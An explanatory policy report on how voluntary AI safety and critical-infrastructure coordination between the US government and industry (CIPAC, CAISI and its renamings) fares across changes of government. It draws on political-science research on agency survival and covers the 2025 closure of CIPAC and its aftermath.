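# How voluntary AI safety coordination between government and industry survives changes of government

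## What is voluntary coordination, and what would it mean for it to survive?

Voluntary AI safety coordination is the work that governments and AI companies do together on the dangers of AI systems when no law requires the companies to take part. American officials and private owners have met on similar terms for about two decades to protect power grids, banks and water systems. Both kinds of work run through coordination bodies, which are standing organisations or forums that companies join by choice to work with government. In 2025 the new Trump administration abolished one of these bodies and kept another under a new name. In March it abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the framework for protected meetings between infrastructure owners and officials, through the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory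 Committees* (2025). In June the Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In either case, the technical work may or may not have continued. After CIPAC ended, infrastructure owners could still talk to officials, though with less legal protection, and a testing institute can keep its offices after losing its testers. To judge whether coordination survived, we need to know what government and industry were getting from each other, what legal basis the body had, and which parts of it did the work.

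### Why companies take part by choice

Companies hold the systems and the data. An electricity operator sees an intrusion on its own network before any official does. An AI developer can give testers a version of its model with the safeguards switched off, whereas a tester with only the public product measures the safeguards as much as the underlying model. Developers frequently supply such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency that houses CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unavailable to the public.

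Government brings intelligence about hostile states and criminals, the standing to bring competitors together, and legal protection. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from several agencies can take part. Legal protection is less visible but may matter as much. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and open their records, and few companies will describe an unrepaired weakness under those conditions. By statute, the secretary of homeland security may exempt a committee from that act, and CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, noted in 2024 that successive secretaries had done so for CIPAC since it began. A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), protects companies that share threat information.

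The evidence on motives is weaker than this tidy exchange suggests. In Nextgov's *Top House cyber lawmaker to press DHS on key infrastructure group's shutdown* (2025), industry representatives praised CIPAC as a way to share information, and experts quoted in Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) feared that its end would weaken intelligence sharing. Many of these people had used the council or worked near it. Companies' public statements also leave out motives they have little reason to advertise, such as hoping to head off regulation.

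### What a coordination body rests on

A body of this kind can be based on a statute, an executive order, a departmental charter, a cooperative agreement or a memorandum with a company. These arrangements differ in who can undo them and how long that takes.

Only Congress can repeal a statute, and it needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Most attempts take months or years, and many fail. A provision attached to a bill that has to pass can move much faster. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) describes a stopgap funding bill with a clause on federal grant rules, which the Senate passed on August 8, 2026, the House accepted on September 1, and the president signed the next day. A statute also protects only what its text covers. A law that requires a testing institute to exist differs from one that only permits a secretary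 to create it, though supporters may describe both institutes as having a basis in statute.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, explains that a later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order. Little slows a president who wants to do so. A 1962 order from President Kennedy routes drafts through the budget office and the Attorney General, but it sets no penalty for skipping those steps, and presidents have issued significant orders without them. A body that rests on an order alone can therefore disappear on a new president's first day, though many survive. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, an order that took effect in September 2025, extended a list of committees and replaced the corresponding list that the previous president had signed two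 years earlier.

A single cabinet member decides whether a departmental charter continues. Under FindLaw's *6 U.S.C. § 451*, any advisory committee of the homeland security secretary ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing, which the secretary can do any number of times for up to two years each. The department can also end a charter early. CIPAC's charter was six months into a renewal when the department ended it, effective March 7, 2025. The public notice appeared six days later, on March 13.

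A cooperative agreement is a federal award in which an agency funds an outside body and takes part in its work. Several of the American centers that pass threat information among companies or local governments have depended on such money. The agency that made the award can end it. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), the original government-wide guidance of 2013 let an agency acting alone terminate an award only if the recipient had broken its terms. Revisions in 2020 and 2024 added a much broader ground. The version in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", provided that the law allows it and the award's terms include the clause. The section sets no minimum notice period. Priorities change with governments, so the clause lets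 a new government end an award even if the recipient has done everything it promised.

In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed to loosen the grant rules further by letting agencies terminate or suspend an award whenever they judged that doing so was in their own interest (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). September's stopgap law bars OMB from finalising the rule through December 11, 2026. In November, a biologists' association that opposes the rule warned that some agencies were already writing parts of it into their own policies (AIBS, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026).

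A memorandum with a company is the lightest of the five, and the only one the company can undo as easily as the government can. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is unusually explicit that it is voluntary and not legally binding, so either side could stop cooperating at any time without breaking a contract. The company gives the UK AI Security Institute priority technical access to its most advanced models under the agreement. The memorandum commits nobody to spend money and gives the company no advantage in government purchasing. It runs for 36 months, which is shorter than a full British parliament.

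Governments often rewrite memoranda instead of dropping them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described both partnerships as ongoing, under updated terms that reflected the new administration's directives. NIST took a similar approach in May 2026 with a research consortium it runs. Existing members did not have to reapply, but the agency might ask them to sign amendments to match the consortium's new direction.

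Most bodies depend on several of these at once. CAISI sits inside NIST by decision of the commerce secretary, gets access to models through memoranda, and pays its staff with money that Congress appropriates. Losing any one of the three would stop most of the testing.

### Three kinds of shock

A change of governing party puts new people in charge of every department at once, on a date known long in advance, and they often want to review what their predecessors built. On January 20, 2025, inauguration day, for example, the acting homeland security secretary issued a memorandum ending all current memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The memorandum removed the members but left the committees themselves for a later decision. A month later, an executive order gave White House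 advisers 30 days to name further committees that the president should close.

Leaders can also change within one government, often with no scheduled date to prepare for. A minister may resign, a director's post may stay empty, or a different office may start giving the instructions, all without any change to laws or charters. In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that officials at the American testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center was by then on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the president was the same one who had kept it open in 2025.

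Laws and funding can lapse without anyone deciding to end them. Some laws, such as CISA 2015, have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. The stopgap law of September 2026 funds American federal agencies only through December 11, so even a body with supportive leaders and a sound mandate could be unable to pay its staff the day after.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence. In the United States in early 2025, the party in power and the individuals in office changed in the same week, so a case from those months cannot show which change did the damage. Disruptions with no election nearby are more informative. The distinction also matters for design, because protection against one shock may be useless against another. A statute protects well against a hostile new president, but poorly if Congress appropriates no money for the work. A memorandum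 has almost no legal force, but it does not expire when Congress misses a budget deadline, although the officials who carry out the tests may be furloughed.

### Technical continuity and the eight components

Technical continuity means that the skilled staff, tools, data, model access and working methods keep functioning when political leaders change. Policy can still change. An elected government may reasonably direct a testing body to different risks, as the Department of Commerce did in 2025 when it told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Continuity fails when the body can no longer do competent work on the questions the current government wants answered.

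Eight components make that checkable from one case to the next.

| Component | What to ask after a shock |
|---|---|
| Legal existence | Does a statute, order, charter or official decision still provide for the body? |
| Mandate | Do its instructions still include the technical work? |
| Money | Can it pay for staff and computing through the year? |
| Staff | Do the people who know the work remain, and does anyone lead them? |
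| Company agreements | Do companies still hand over what a serious test needs? |
| Data and tools | Can staff still reach, run and update the test sets, software and past results? |
| Legal protections | Can companies share sensitive facts without fear of lawsuits or disclosure? |
| Publication | Do the findings still reach people who can act on them? |

The work itself happens through staff, company agreements, and data and tools. The other five make that work possible or useful. They are easier to see from outside, which is one reason observers tend to overrate them.

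A the body set up to coordinate with industry can survive a change of government even if most of the coordination stops. Suppose a parliament creates a Model Testing Office by statute. The Office has 30 staff, memoranda with four AI developers, and a private set of test questions about biological weapons that it revises every few months. A new government leaves the statute alone, but it freezes hiring and moves the director to another post. Within a year, 18 staff have left, two developers have let their memoranda expire, and nobody has revised the test questions. The Office still has its name, its legal basis and a line in the budget, but its remaining staff can only report on models that have already been in wide use for months.

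Now suppose the new government repeals the statute and publicly closes the Office. Twenty-six of the 30 move to the national measurement laboratory and take the servers and the questions with them. All four developers sign new memoranda with the laboratory, and testing resumes after five weeks. Someone who only counted surviving institutions would record the first case as a success and this one as a failure.

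In real cases, even a single component can be hard to score. The same Associated Press story, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the American center as having no permanent leader and as having stopped publishing its research. Eleven days earlier, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) had reported that Scale, an AI company, had released DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the center. Scoring publication as "lost" would be too harsh, since some output was still reaching the public through a partner, but a company's benchmark is a poor substitute for a government's findings about particular models.

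### Why AI testing is sensitive to interruption

Access to models is the clearest reason that interruptions matter. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its public release, so the developer's launch date sets the deadline. The 2024 memoranda, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, provided for access both before and after release. A late test is therefore still possible and useful, but it cannot lead to a fix before the public has the model. If CAISI's 40-odd evaluations began with those memoranda, it averaged about two a month up to May 2026, and a six-month stoppage at that pace would have meant about a dozen fewer evaluations.

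Access also depends on trust in particular people and procedures. A company that hands over an unreleased model without its safeguards relies on the testers not to leak it. After a break, new officials may have to earn that trust again, even if the memorandum has not changed.

The argument from scarce specialists relies more on inference. CAISI needs people who understand machine learning and also know about network intrusion, pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the developers whose models they test would often be glad to hire them. ABC News called the center "tiny", and in a team that small, two or three resignations could end work on a whole subject. Replacements for classified work need security clearances, which can take months. Recovery is therefore likely to be slow, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate how long it would take.

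Evaluation tools also go out of date. Once every new model passes a test, the score barely helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and someone has to write a harder test. Developers also change their safeguards, so last year's methods of getting round them may no longer work. NIST evidently expected this, since it drafted the 2026 agreements to allow a quick response to advances in AI. After a six-month pause, a testing team faces new models, and its tests may be too easy for them, whereas a water-sector council that misses two quarterly meetings can resume with much the same people and equipment to discuss.

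## What does research on government agencies say about which ones last?

For fifty years, political scientists have counted how many American government agencies have ended. Comparable counts of voluntary coordination bodies are hard to find, so the agency studies are the closest thing to a base rate for whether bodies such as CIPAC and CAISI will last.

### How often agencies end

Research that counts surviving agencies began with Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman listed the agencies that existed inside federal executive departments in 1923 and checked which were still there in 1973. Only 27, about 15%, were gone, and he concluded that agencies are very durable, though not immortal.

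A generation later, David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) reached nearly the opposite result. Lewis used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by 1997. The article gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Most of the gap comes from how Kaufman and Lewis chose their agencies. Every agency on Kaufman's 1923 list had already survived its earliest days, and his two snapshots missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1935 to 1946. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) quotes his admission that the selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". He also left out independent agencies, which may be less likely to last than bureaus inside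 a department. Kaufman's 15% over 50 years is about 0.3% a year, while Lewis's 251 endings in roughly 6,500 agency-years come to nearly 4% a year. Lewis's rate is the better starting point for a young body.

Lewis's figure also depends on what he counts as an ending. He counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all change, even if many of its staff stay on, but not if it only changes its name or moves whole to a new parent organization. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they closed two science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The US Geological Survey absorbed the National Biological Service, including most of its staff and work. Under Lewis's rules, each closure would count as one ending, although the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century, was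 too old to be in his data. The 59% is therefore a poor measure of how much work stopped, and Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up a function.

### Measuring risk year by year

A simple percentage treats an agency from 1947 and one from 1996 alike, though the second had barely a year in which to fail. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to follow patients, deals with this by asking what share of the bodies still alive at the start of a year ended during it. That share is the hazard rate, *h*. A body that is still open when the study stops counts as having lasted at least that long. The chance of lasting *T* years is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

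S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

A hypothetical body might face a 2% risk of termination in an ordinary year and a 10% risk in a transition year. Over 12 years with three transition years, its chance of lasting would be 0.98⁹ × 0.90³, or about 61%. It would have an 83% chance of surviving the nine ordinary years alone and a 73% chance of surviving the three transition years alone, so the transition years are the greater threat even though they make up only a quarter of the period. If some protection halved the risk in every year, the chance of lasting all 12 years would rise to 78%.

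Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each feature of an agency or its surroundings multiplies the agency's risk of being terminated. A feature with coefficient β multiplies that risk by e^β. A second article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004), reports a coefficient of 0.50 for having a president from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, the risk is 65% higher, which would raise a 2% yearly risk to only 3.3%.

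The estimate also covers every year the other party holds the White House, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the handover. Lewis's coefficient for the arrival of a new administration implies that the hazard rises by about 25%, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. In the 2002 article's worst case, control of both the presidency and Congress passes from one party to the other, and the hazard rises by more than 260% in the new administration's first year. That would raise a 2% hazard to about 7%, compared with 10% in the invented example.

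### What raises and lowers the risk

The main studies compare as follows. The percentages for Carpenter and Lewis, and for statutes in Lewis's 2004 article, are converted from the published coefficients.

| Study | Sample and method | Share ended | President from a different party than at founding | Basis in statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, 1976 | Agencies in executive departments in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | Not tested | No difference |
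| Lewis, 2002 | 426 agencies from 1946–97; Cox model | 59% | Risk 67% higher | Risk about half |
| Lewis, 2004 | 423 agencies from 1946–97; Cox and survival-time models | 59% | Risk 65% higher | Risk 46% lower |
| Carpenter and Lewis, 2004 | 398 agencies from 1946–97, without temporary ones; several hazard models | 57% | Risk 62% higher | Risk 65% lower than under an executive order |
| Boin and colleagues, 2010 | 63 agencies from 1933–36, followed to 2007; Cox model | 75% | No significant effect | No significant effect |

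The three middle rows rest on versions of one dataset, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found fairly good evidence that an agency's risk of being closed rises for some years after its founding and then falls. An older view held that agencies are most fragile at birth and grow safer as they gain allies. Carpenter and Lewis reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare bad events, such as a scandal or a visible failure. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, politicians should wait for such evidence before doing it. The timing of the peak is less certain. The paper gives it as five years in the abstract and twelve in the conclusion, and the estimates from one of its models do not distinguish a peak in year two from one in year five.

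The same article reports, surprisingly, that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, perhaps because closing one costs money at first, in severance pay and in concessions to its defenders. The finding is fragile, since in one model it is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the number of new agencies that year. The effect would also matter less for a body with a few dozen staff, which costs little to close.

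For agencies without a statute, survival may depend on the type of executive decision that created them. Carpenter and Lewis's Cox estimate implies that agencies created by departmental order faced about a third less risk of termination than those created by executive order, though the difference is barely statistically significant. CAISI exists by decision of the commerce secretary, so it belongs in the departmental group.

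Boin and colleagues studied 63 New Deal agencies because they shared a president, a Congress and an economic crisis, which rules out many rival explanations for how long they lasted. Over half lasted no more than 12 years, and Democrats, the party that had created them, closed 83% of those that ended. Agencies based on a statute lasted 37 years on average, against less than nine for the eight based on an executive or departmental order, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors. Sunset clauses did not significantly shorten an agency's life either. Agencies outside any existing department faced a higher risk of closure at first, but a lower one after about five and a half years. The sample is small enough that a real effect of statutes could easily go undetected, but the results do show that the party that creates agencies also closes many of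 them, especially once the emergency has passed.

### Why politicians protect agencies, and whether it works

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that the politicians who create an agency have reason to protect it from hostile successors. A governing coalition expects to lose power some day, and the interest groups behind it value a policy less if it may last only until then. So the coalition writes a detailed statute, gives the agency's heads fixed terms, or limits how many commissioners may come from one party. These measures make the agency harder for opponents to redirect, and sometimes worse at its job. Moe wrote that the structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission was "a means of political attack and defense" (quoted in adambrown.info's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*).

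Lewis saw a problem with this reasoning. The coalition insulates its agency because it fears losing an election, but the winners can repeal the insulation. One reason the insulation can survive is that any American law is hard to pass, particularly when different parties control Congress and the White House. Lewis adds that Congress is less inclined to close insulated agencies, because they follow presidents less closely and so stay nearer to what members at the political center of Congress want. Those members' preferences shift slowly, while a new president can reverse policy in a day.

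Lewis assumes that link instead of measuring it, but he has indirect evidence for it. Agencies whose heads served fixed terms had about a 35% chance of lasting 50 years, against 25% for others, even though a fixed term does nothing to make an agency harder to abolish. Rules that balance the parties on a commission more than doubled the chance. Among comparisons based on more than a few agency endings, the largest difference was for agencies exempt from the usual White House budget review, which had a nearly 60% chance of lasting 50 years, against 20% for others.

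Congress may simply give the best protection to agencies it already means to keep. Lewis adjusts for an agency's function and for divided government at its founding, but he had no direct measure of how strongly outside groups supported each agency. The protection may also have a democratic drawback. As a senator, Harry Truman wanted transport regulation kept outside presidents' control, but as president he complained about the fragmented system that resulted.

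Parliamentary systems offer less of this protection, because a new majority can usually change the law quickly. Moe and Michael Caldwell, whose work Lewis summarises, argue that politicians in these systems protect a policy by spreading its benefits widely and organising the people who gain from it. On that view, the British AI Security Institute's survival depends less on a statute than on how many departments and companies would object if it were closed.

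### What keeps companies in

Unlike an agency, which can survive on government support alone, a coordination body also needs its members to stay. Research on why members stay is mostly theory and case studies, with few survival rates.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) describes the temptation to let others do the work. A bank, for example, gains from a safer banking sector whether or not it helps make the sector safe. Olson's remedy was a benefit that only contributors receive. A threat alert sent only to members is such a benefit, but a published safety evaluation is not, because developers that refused to take part can read it too. Participating developers therefore need some other return, such as private findings about their own models or the goodwill of officials.

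Such returns can keep members in a programme without getting them to do much work. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a voluntary environmental and safety programme in the American chemical industry, and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members who did little, so a company could benefit from its reputation while leaving the effort to others. A full list of signatories is likewise weak evidence that an AI testing body gets serious access to models.

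Trust matters as well. Chris Ansell and Alison Gash reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies and outside groups made decisions together, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). Trust tended to grow through face-to-face meetings and small early successes, and people had less reason to keep taking part if they could get what they wanted elsewhere. An AI company with direct access to the White House may find a testing center less useful.

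Relying on one funder is a different weakness. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organization that gets a vital resource from one supplier is exposed to that supplier's demands. If an information sharing center depends on a single federal award, a change in the funding agency's priorities can be as serious as abolition. A second funder reduces this exposure but brings its own demands, since companies that pay for a center may want it to serve paying members first.

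### Predictions for the later cases

Taken together, this research makes six predictions that the cases can test.

1. A change of party endangers a body more than a change of leaders within one government, and the danger is greatest when the incoming party also controls Congress.
2. Bodies with a statute outlast those that rest on an order or a department's decision.
3. Risk peaks somewhere between the second and twelfth years, so old bodies are comparatively safe.
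4. Closures follow visible failures. Carpenter and Lewis derived this from their theory but did not test it.
5. When a body closes, most of its functions reappear elsewhere in government.
6. Companies stay while they get something they cannot get elsewhere, and a body with a single funder shrinks when that funder leaves, whatever its legal status.

The new Trump administration abolished CIPAC and kept the US AI Safety Institute under another name, although the first three would have suggested in January 2025 that the institute was more at risk. CIPAC was almost 19 years old and dated from the Republican presidency of George W. Bush, so by Lewis's coding Donald Trump was a friendly president. The institute was in its second year, had no statute of its own, and came from a Democratic administration, while Republicans now held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

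Two cases cannot overturn a statistical tendency, but the tendency also may not apply to bodies that coordinate AI safety. Lewis left out advisory bodies, educational and research institutions, and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. CIPAC is an advisory body, and a small testing center could count as a research institution or be too small for the manual. His measure also misses agencies that decline without closing. Carpenter and Lewis set aside agencies that existed in name only after budget cuts, because they considered such cases rare and likely to end in formal closure. That may be reasonable for large agencies, but less so for a testing team as small as CAISI's.

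Above all, the agencies in these studies did not depend on companies that were free to leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing body has agreements with four developers, and that each has an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all four remain after one four-year presidential term is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, even if the government makes no changes to the body. Real departures would not be independent, since one developer's exit could make it easier for its rivals to leave.

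## Why did the US infrastructure councils last 19 years and then end at once?

CIPAC ended because the government closed it, not because companies left, although infrastructure companies can leave a coordination body whenever they like, as AI developers can. The Department of Homeland Security created CIPAC in 2006 on its secretary's authority, and later secretaries renewed it. Kristi Noem, the secretary at the time, closed it in March 2025. The department then took almost 16 months to set up a replacement.

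### How the councils worked

CIPAC brought together two kinds of council in each of 16 sectors, such as water, energy and finance. Owners and operators formed a sector coordinating council to represent them, which was "self-organized, self-run, and self-governed" under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022). The federal agency responsible for the sector chaired a matching government coordinating council of federal, state, local and tribal officials. That agency had to confirm each year that the companies' council represented its sector in a balanced way, but the companies chose the council's members.

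Each council could meet alone without special legal protection. But when companies and officials met to agree on advice for the federal government, the group could count as an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advance notice, balanced membership, open meetings and open records.

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, lets the secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from the open-meeting law, provided the department publishes a notice of each committee's purpose and membership. CIPAC was one of these committees. A company that joined a recognised sector council became a CIPAC member as soon as CISA's secretariat received notice. Any group of members, from a whole sector to a small working group on one threat, could then meet officials under the exemption.

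A CISA official had to approve and call each meeting. Another CISA employee attended, kept the discussion within CIPAC's remit and could adjourn it. The secretariat recorded who came, what they discussed and what they recommended. Meetings were normally closed, though CISA could open one after consulting the councils' leaders. Participants could not share what they heard with the press without written permission, or use CIPAC to pursue government contracts. The charter estimated the cost at five full-time staff and about $1.1 million a year, and companies usually paid their own expenses.

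The exemption was narrower than many participants assumed. A former CISA official pointed out in a 2026 CyberScoop opinion piece, *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, that CIPAC's records were still subject to Freedom of Information Act requests. To keep a document private, a company had to mark it under another law that protects sensitive information. The charter also contained no protection against lawsuits or antitrust claims, although companies later said they had relied on such protection.

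### Nineteen years of renewals

A committee of this kind ends after two years unless it is extended, so CIPAC repeatedly needed a new signature to continue. CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) gives its founding date as March 24, 2006. The dates of later charters come from DHS's *The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2015), CISA's *Notice of Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2019), and Federal Register notices (2020, 2023).

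| Date | President | Homeland security secretary | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24, 2006 | George W. Bush | Michael Chertoff | Created CIPAC |
| December 7, 2014 | Barack Obama | Jeh Johnson | Signed a revised charter |
| November 30, 2018 | Donald Trump | Kirstjen Nielsen | Renewed it |
| November 30, 2020 | Donald Trump | Chad Wolf (acting) | Renewed it, with new guidelines on how councils form and govern themselves |
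| November 29, 2022 | Joe Biden | Alejandro Mayorkas | Renewed it, with new rules on ethics training |
| September 9, 2024 | Joe Biden | Alejandro Mayorkas | Renewed it, with administrative updates |
| March 7, 2025 | Donald Trump | Kristi Noem | Closed it |

The two-year limit implies some renewals that the table leaves out. The Obama administration must have extended CIPAC by January 2011, and again by early December 2016. CIPAC therefore survived changes of party in the White House in 2009, 2017 and 2021, and each new administration renewed it.

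The timing of charter renewals helped the councils last. Wolf's renewal came less than four weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, so the Biden administration inherited a charter with 22 months left. The 2016 extension would have given Trump's first administration about as long. A new secretary could leave CIPAC alone for most of two years while the department worked with the councils. When the decision came due, renewal required a signature and the continued support of a few staff, while refusal meant a quarrel with banks, utilities and hospitals.

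Trump's own department had renewed CIPAC twice, so partisan hostility is a poor explanation for its end. Like earlier secretaries, Noem had a charter with time left to run. It was valid until September 2026, so CIPAC would have continued through 2025 if she had done nothing. She was the first secretary to choose to end it.

### How it ended

On February 19, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14217, which told senior officials to identify government bodies and advisory committees they considered unnecessary. The Department of Homeland Security cited the order when it closed CIPAC. The same notice ended a council on academic partnerships, a tribal advisory council and a committee on data privacy, among others, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The department classed them all as "discretionary", meaning that no statute required them. This classification does not take into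 account how useful a committee is.

The law made closure easy. Section 871 requires a public notice when the secretary creates an exempt committee, but not when the secretary closes one. Section 872 bars the secretary from using the department's reorganisation powers to abolish anything that a statute requires, but this did not protect CIPAC, because Congress had allowed the secretary to create such committees but had not required this one.

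The administration gave only brief public reasons for the closures. Tricia McLaughlin, a department spokesperson, told Axios that they would cut waste and "eliminate redundancies to create a more efficient, streamlined department." Officials also described CIPAC as too inflexible for modern threats, in statements that Smart Cities Dive called vague. A former department official made the case more fully in *Sources*, a CyberScoop story from January 2026. The official said that every new council needed its own charter and approval at the secretary's level, which produced a "waterfall effect" of bureaucracy and made broad conversations hard to arrange.

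Some people in industry agreed that CIPAC needed replacing. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, told Axios that CIPAC's structure was fundamentally flawed and that "what we are doing is not working at all". The former CISA official who wrote for CyberScoop had worked with the sector councils for more than a decade and complained more mildly that membership could be stagnant, the quality of advice varied, and the system dealt with sectors one at a time even when a threat crossed several.

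CIPAC's charter partly supports this. To start a cross-sector working group, an agency normally had to consult CISA, get a council's agreement, find a co-chair among the members and file a charter for the group. But an agency could also set up an emergency group with itself as sole chair, and CISA could charter cross-sector groups on its own. Earlier secretaries had rewritten CIPAC's charter at several renewals, and the department could have done so again to loosen the remaining requirements.

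The argument about waste is weaker because CIPAC had only five staff and $1.1 million. Carpenter and Lewis theorize that politicians close agencies after a visible failure, such as a scandal or a botched response to an attack, but the department did not cite one.

None of the reasons required the department to close CIPAC before it had a replacement. The 2024 charter would have lasted until September 9, 2026, ten weeks after the new framework appeared. The department could have designed the whole replacement while companies and officials kept meeting under the old rules.

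CISA seems to have expected a much shorter gap. On a call with CIPAC members on March 14, 2025, a week after the closure took effect, it described a plan to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells. An industry source told Axios that CISA planned to introduce the replacement within the next quarter.

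In January 2026 Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electricity utilities, told Congress that the department had described the replacement as ready to publish. That may have been optimistic, since the former department official said in the same month that legal liability was still unresolved. The replacement appeared on July 1, so more than a third of the gap came after industry had heard that the text was ready. Smart Cities Dive attributed the delay to leadership turmoil at the department, where Markwayne Mullin had by then replaced Noem. Turnover within one government appears to have prolonged a disruption that began with a change of party.

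### What stopped and what carried on

The sector coordinating councils survived the closure because they had never belonged to the government. Their members could still meet among themselves, and any company could still talk to an agency on its own. CISA said publicly that the councils' work would continue. The Critical Infrastructure Cross-Sector Council, which industry runs to link the sectors, descends from a partnership founded in 1999, before CIPAC existed, according to its *Critical Infrastructure Cross Sector Council Charter* (2023). Industry groups from different sectors still held their regular call to exchange intelligence in March 2025, and Axios's source expected the calls to continue without a break.

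Government also had other channels for working with industry. CISA still ran its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which the agency and companies work together against current attacks, and the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency had their own centers. The former CISA official argued that none of these replaced the sector councils, which gave each sector a steady place to work out with government how best to help owners and operators.

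The councils lost the power to meet officials as a group and agree on advice without triggering the open-meeting law. That legal loss was fairly narrow, but companies pulled back further. The oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cybersecurity working group until the department restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute. Representatives of several sectors told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that they had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that many owners and operators also lost access to federal threat intelligence and support.

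Caution probably explains much of the difference. Under CIPAC, a CISA employee in the room was responsible for compliance, so nobody had to decide when a conversation with several agencies and competitors became a meeting of an illegal advisory committee. Without that employee, a lawyer advising a pipeline company would have had trouble saying exactly when that happened, so the safest advice was to say nothing.

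It is hard to say how much security the country lost. The witnesses are mostly trade associations and unnamed industry representatives who wanted CIPAC back, and they described lost conversations but did not trace any breach to that loss. The oil and gas example is stronger evidence than the general complaints because it concerns a specific product that the government stopped receiving.

Congress reacted quickly but did not agree on a remedy. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, warned that vulnerabilities would increase if companies stopped sharing information, and promised to raise the matter with the administration. Some members wanted to write explicit authority for CIPAC into the renewal of CISA 2015, the information-sharing law, while others wanted to revive CIPAC sooner. Meanwhile, companies organised on their own. *New cybersecurity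 industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes one such effort, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure.

### The two review and advisory boards

The department's other closures in 2025 included two bodies closer to AI safety work. One was the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts investigated major cyberattacks and published the lessons. The department set it up in 2022, as an executive order from President Biden required. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. In 2024 it published a severe account of how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service, which suggests that a voluntary inquiry can still criticise a powerful company.

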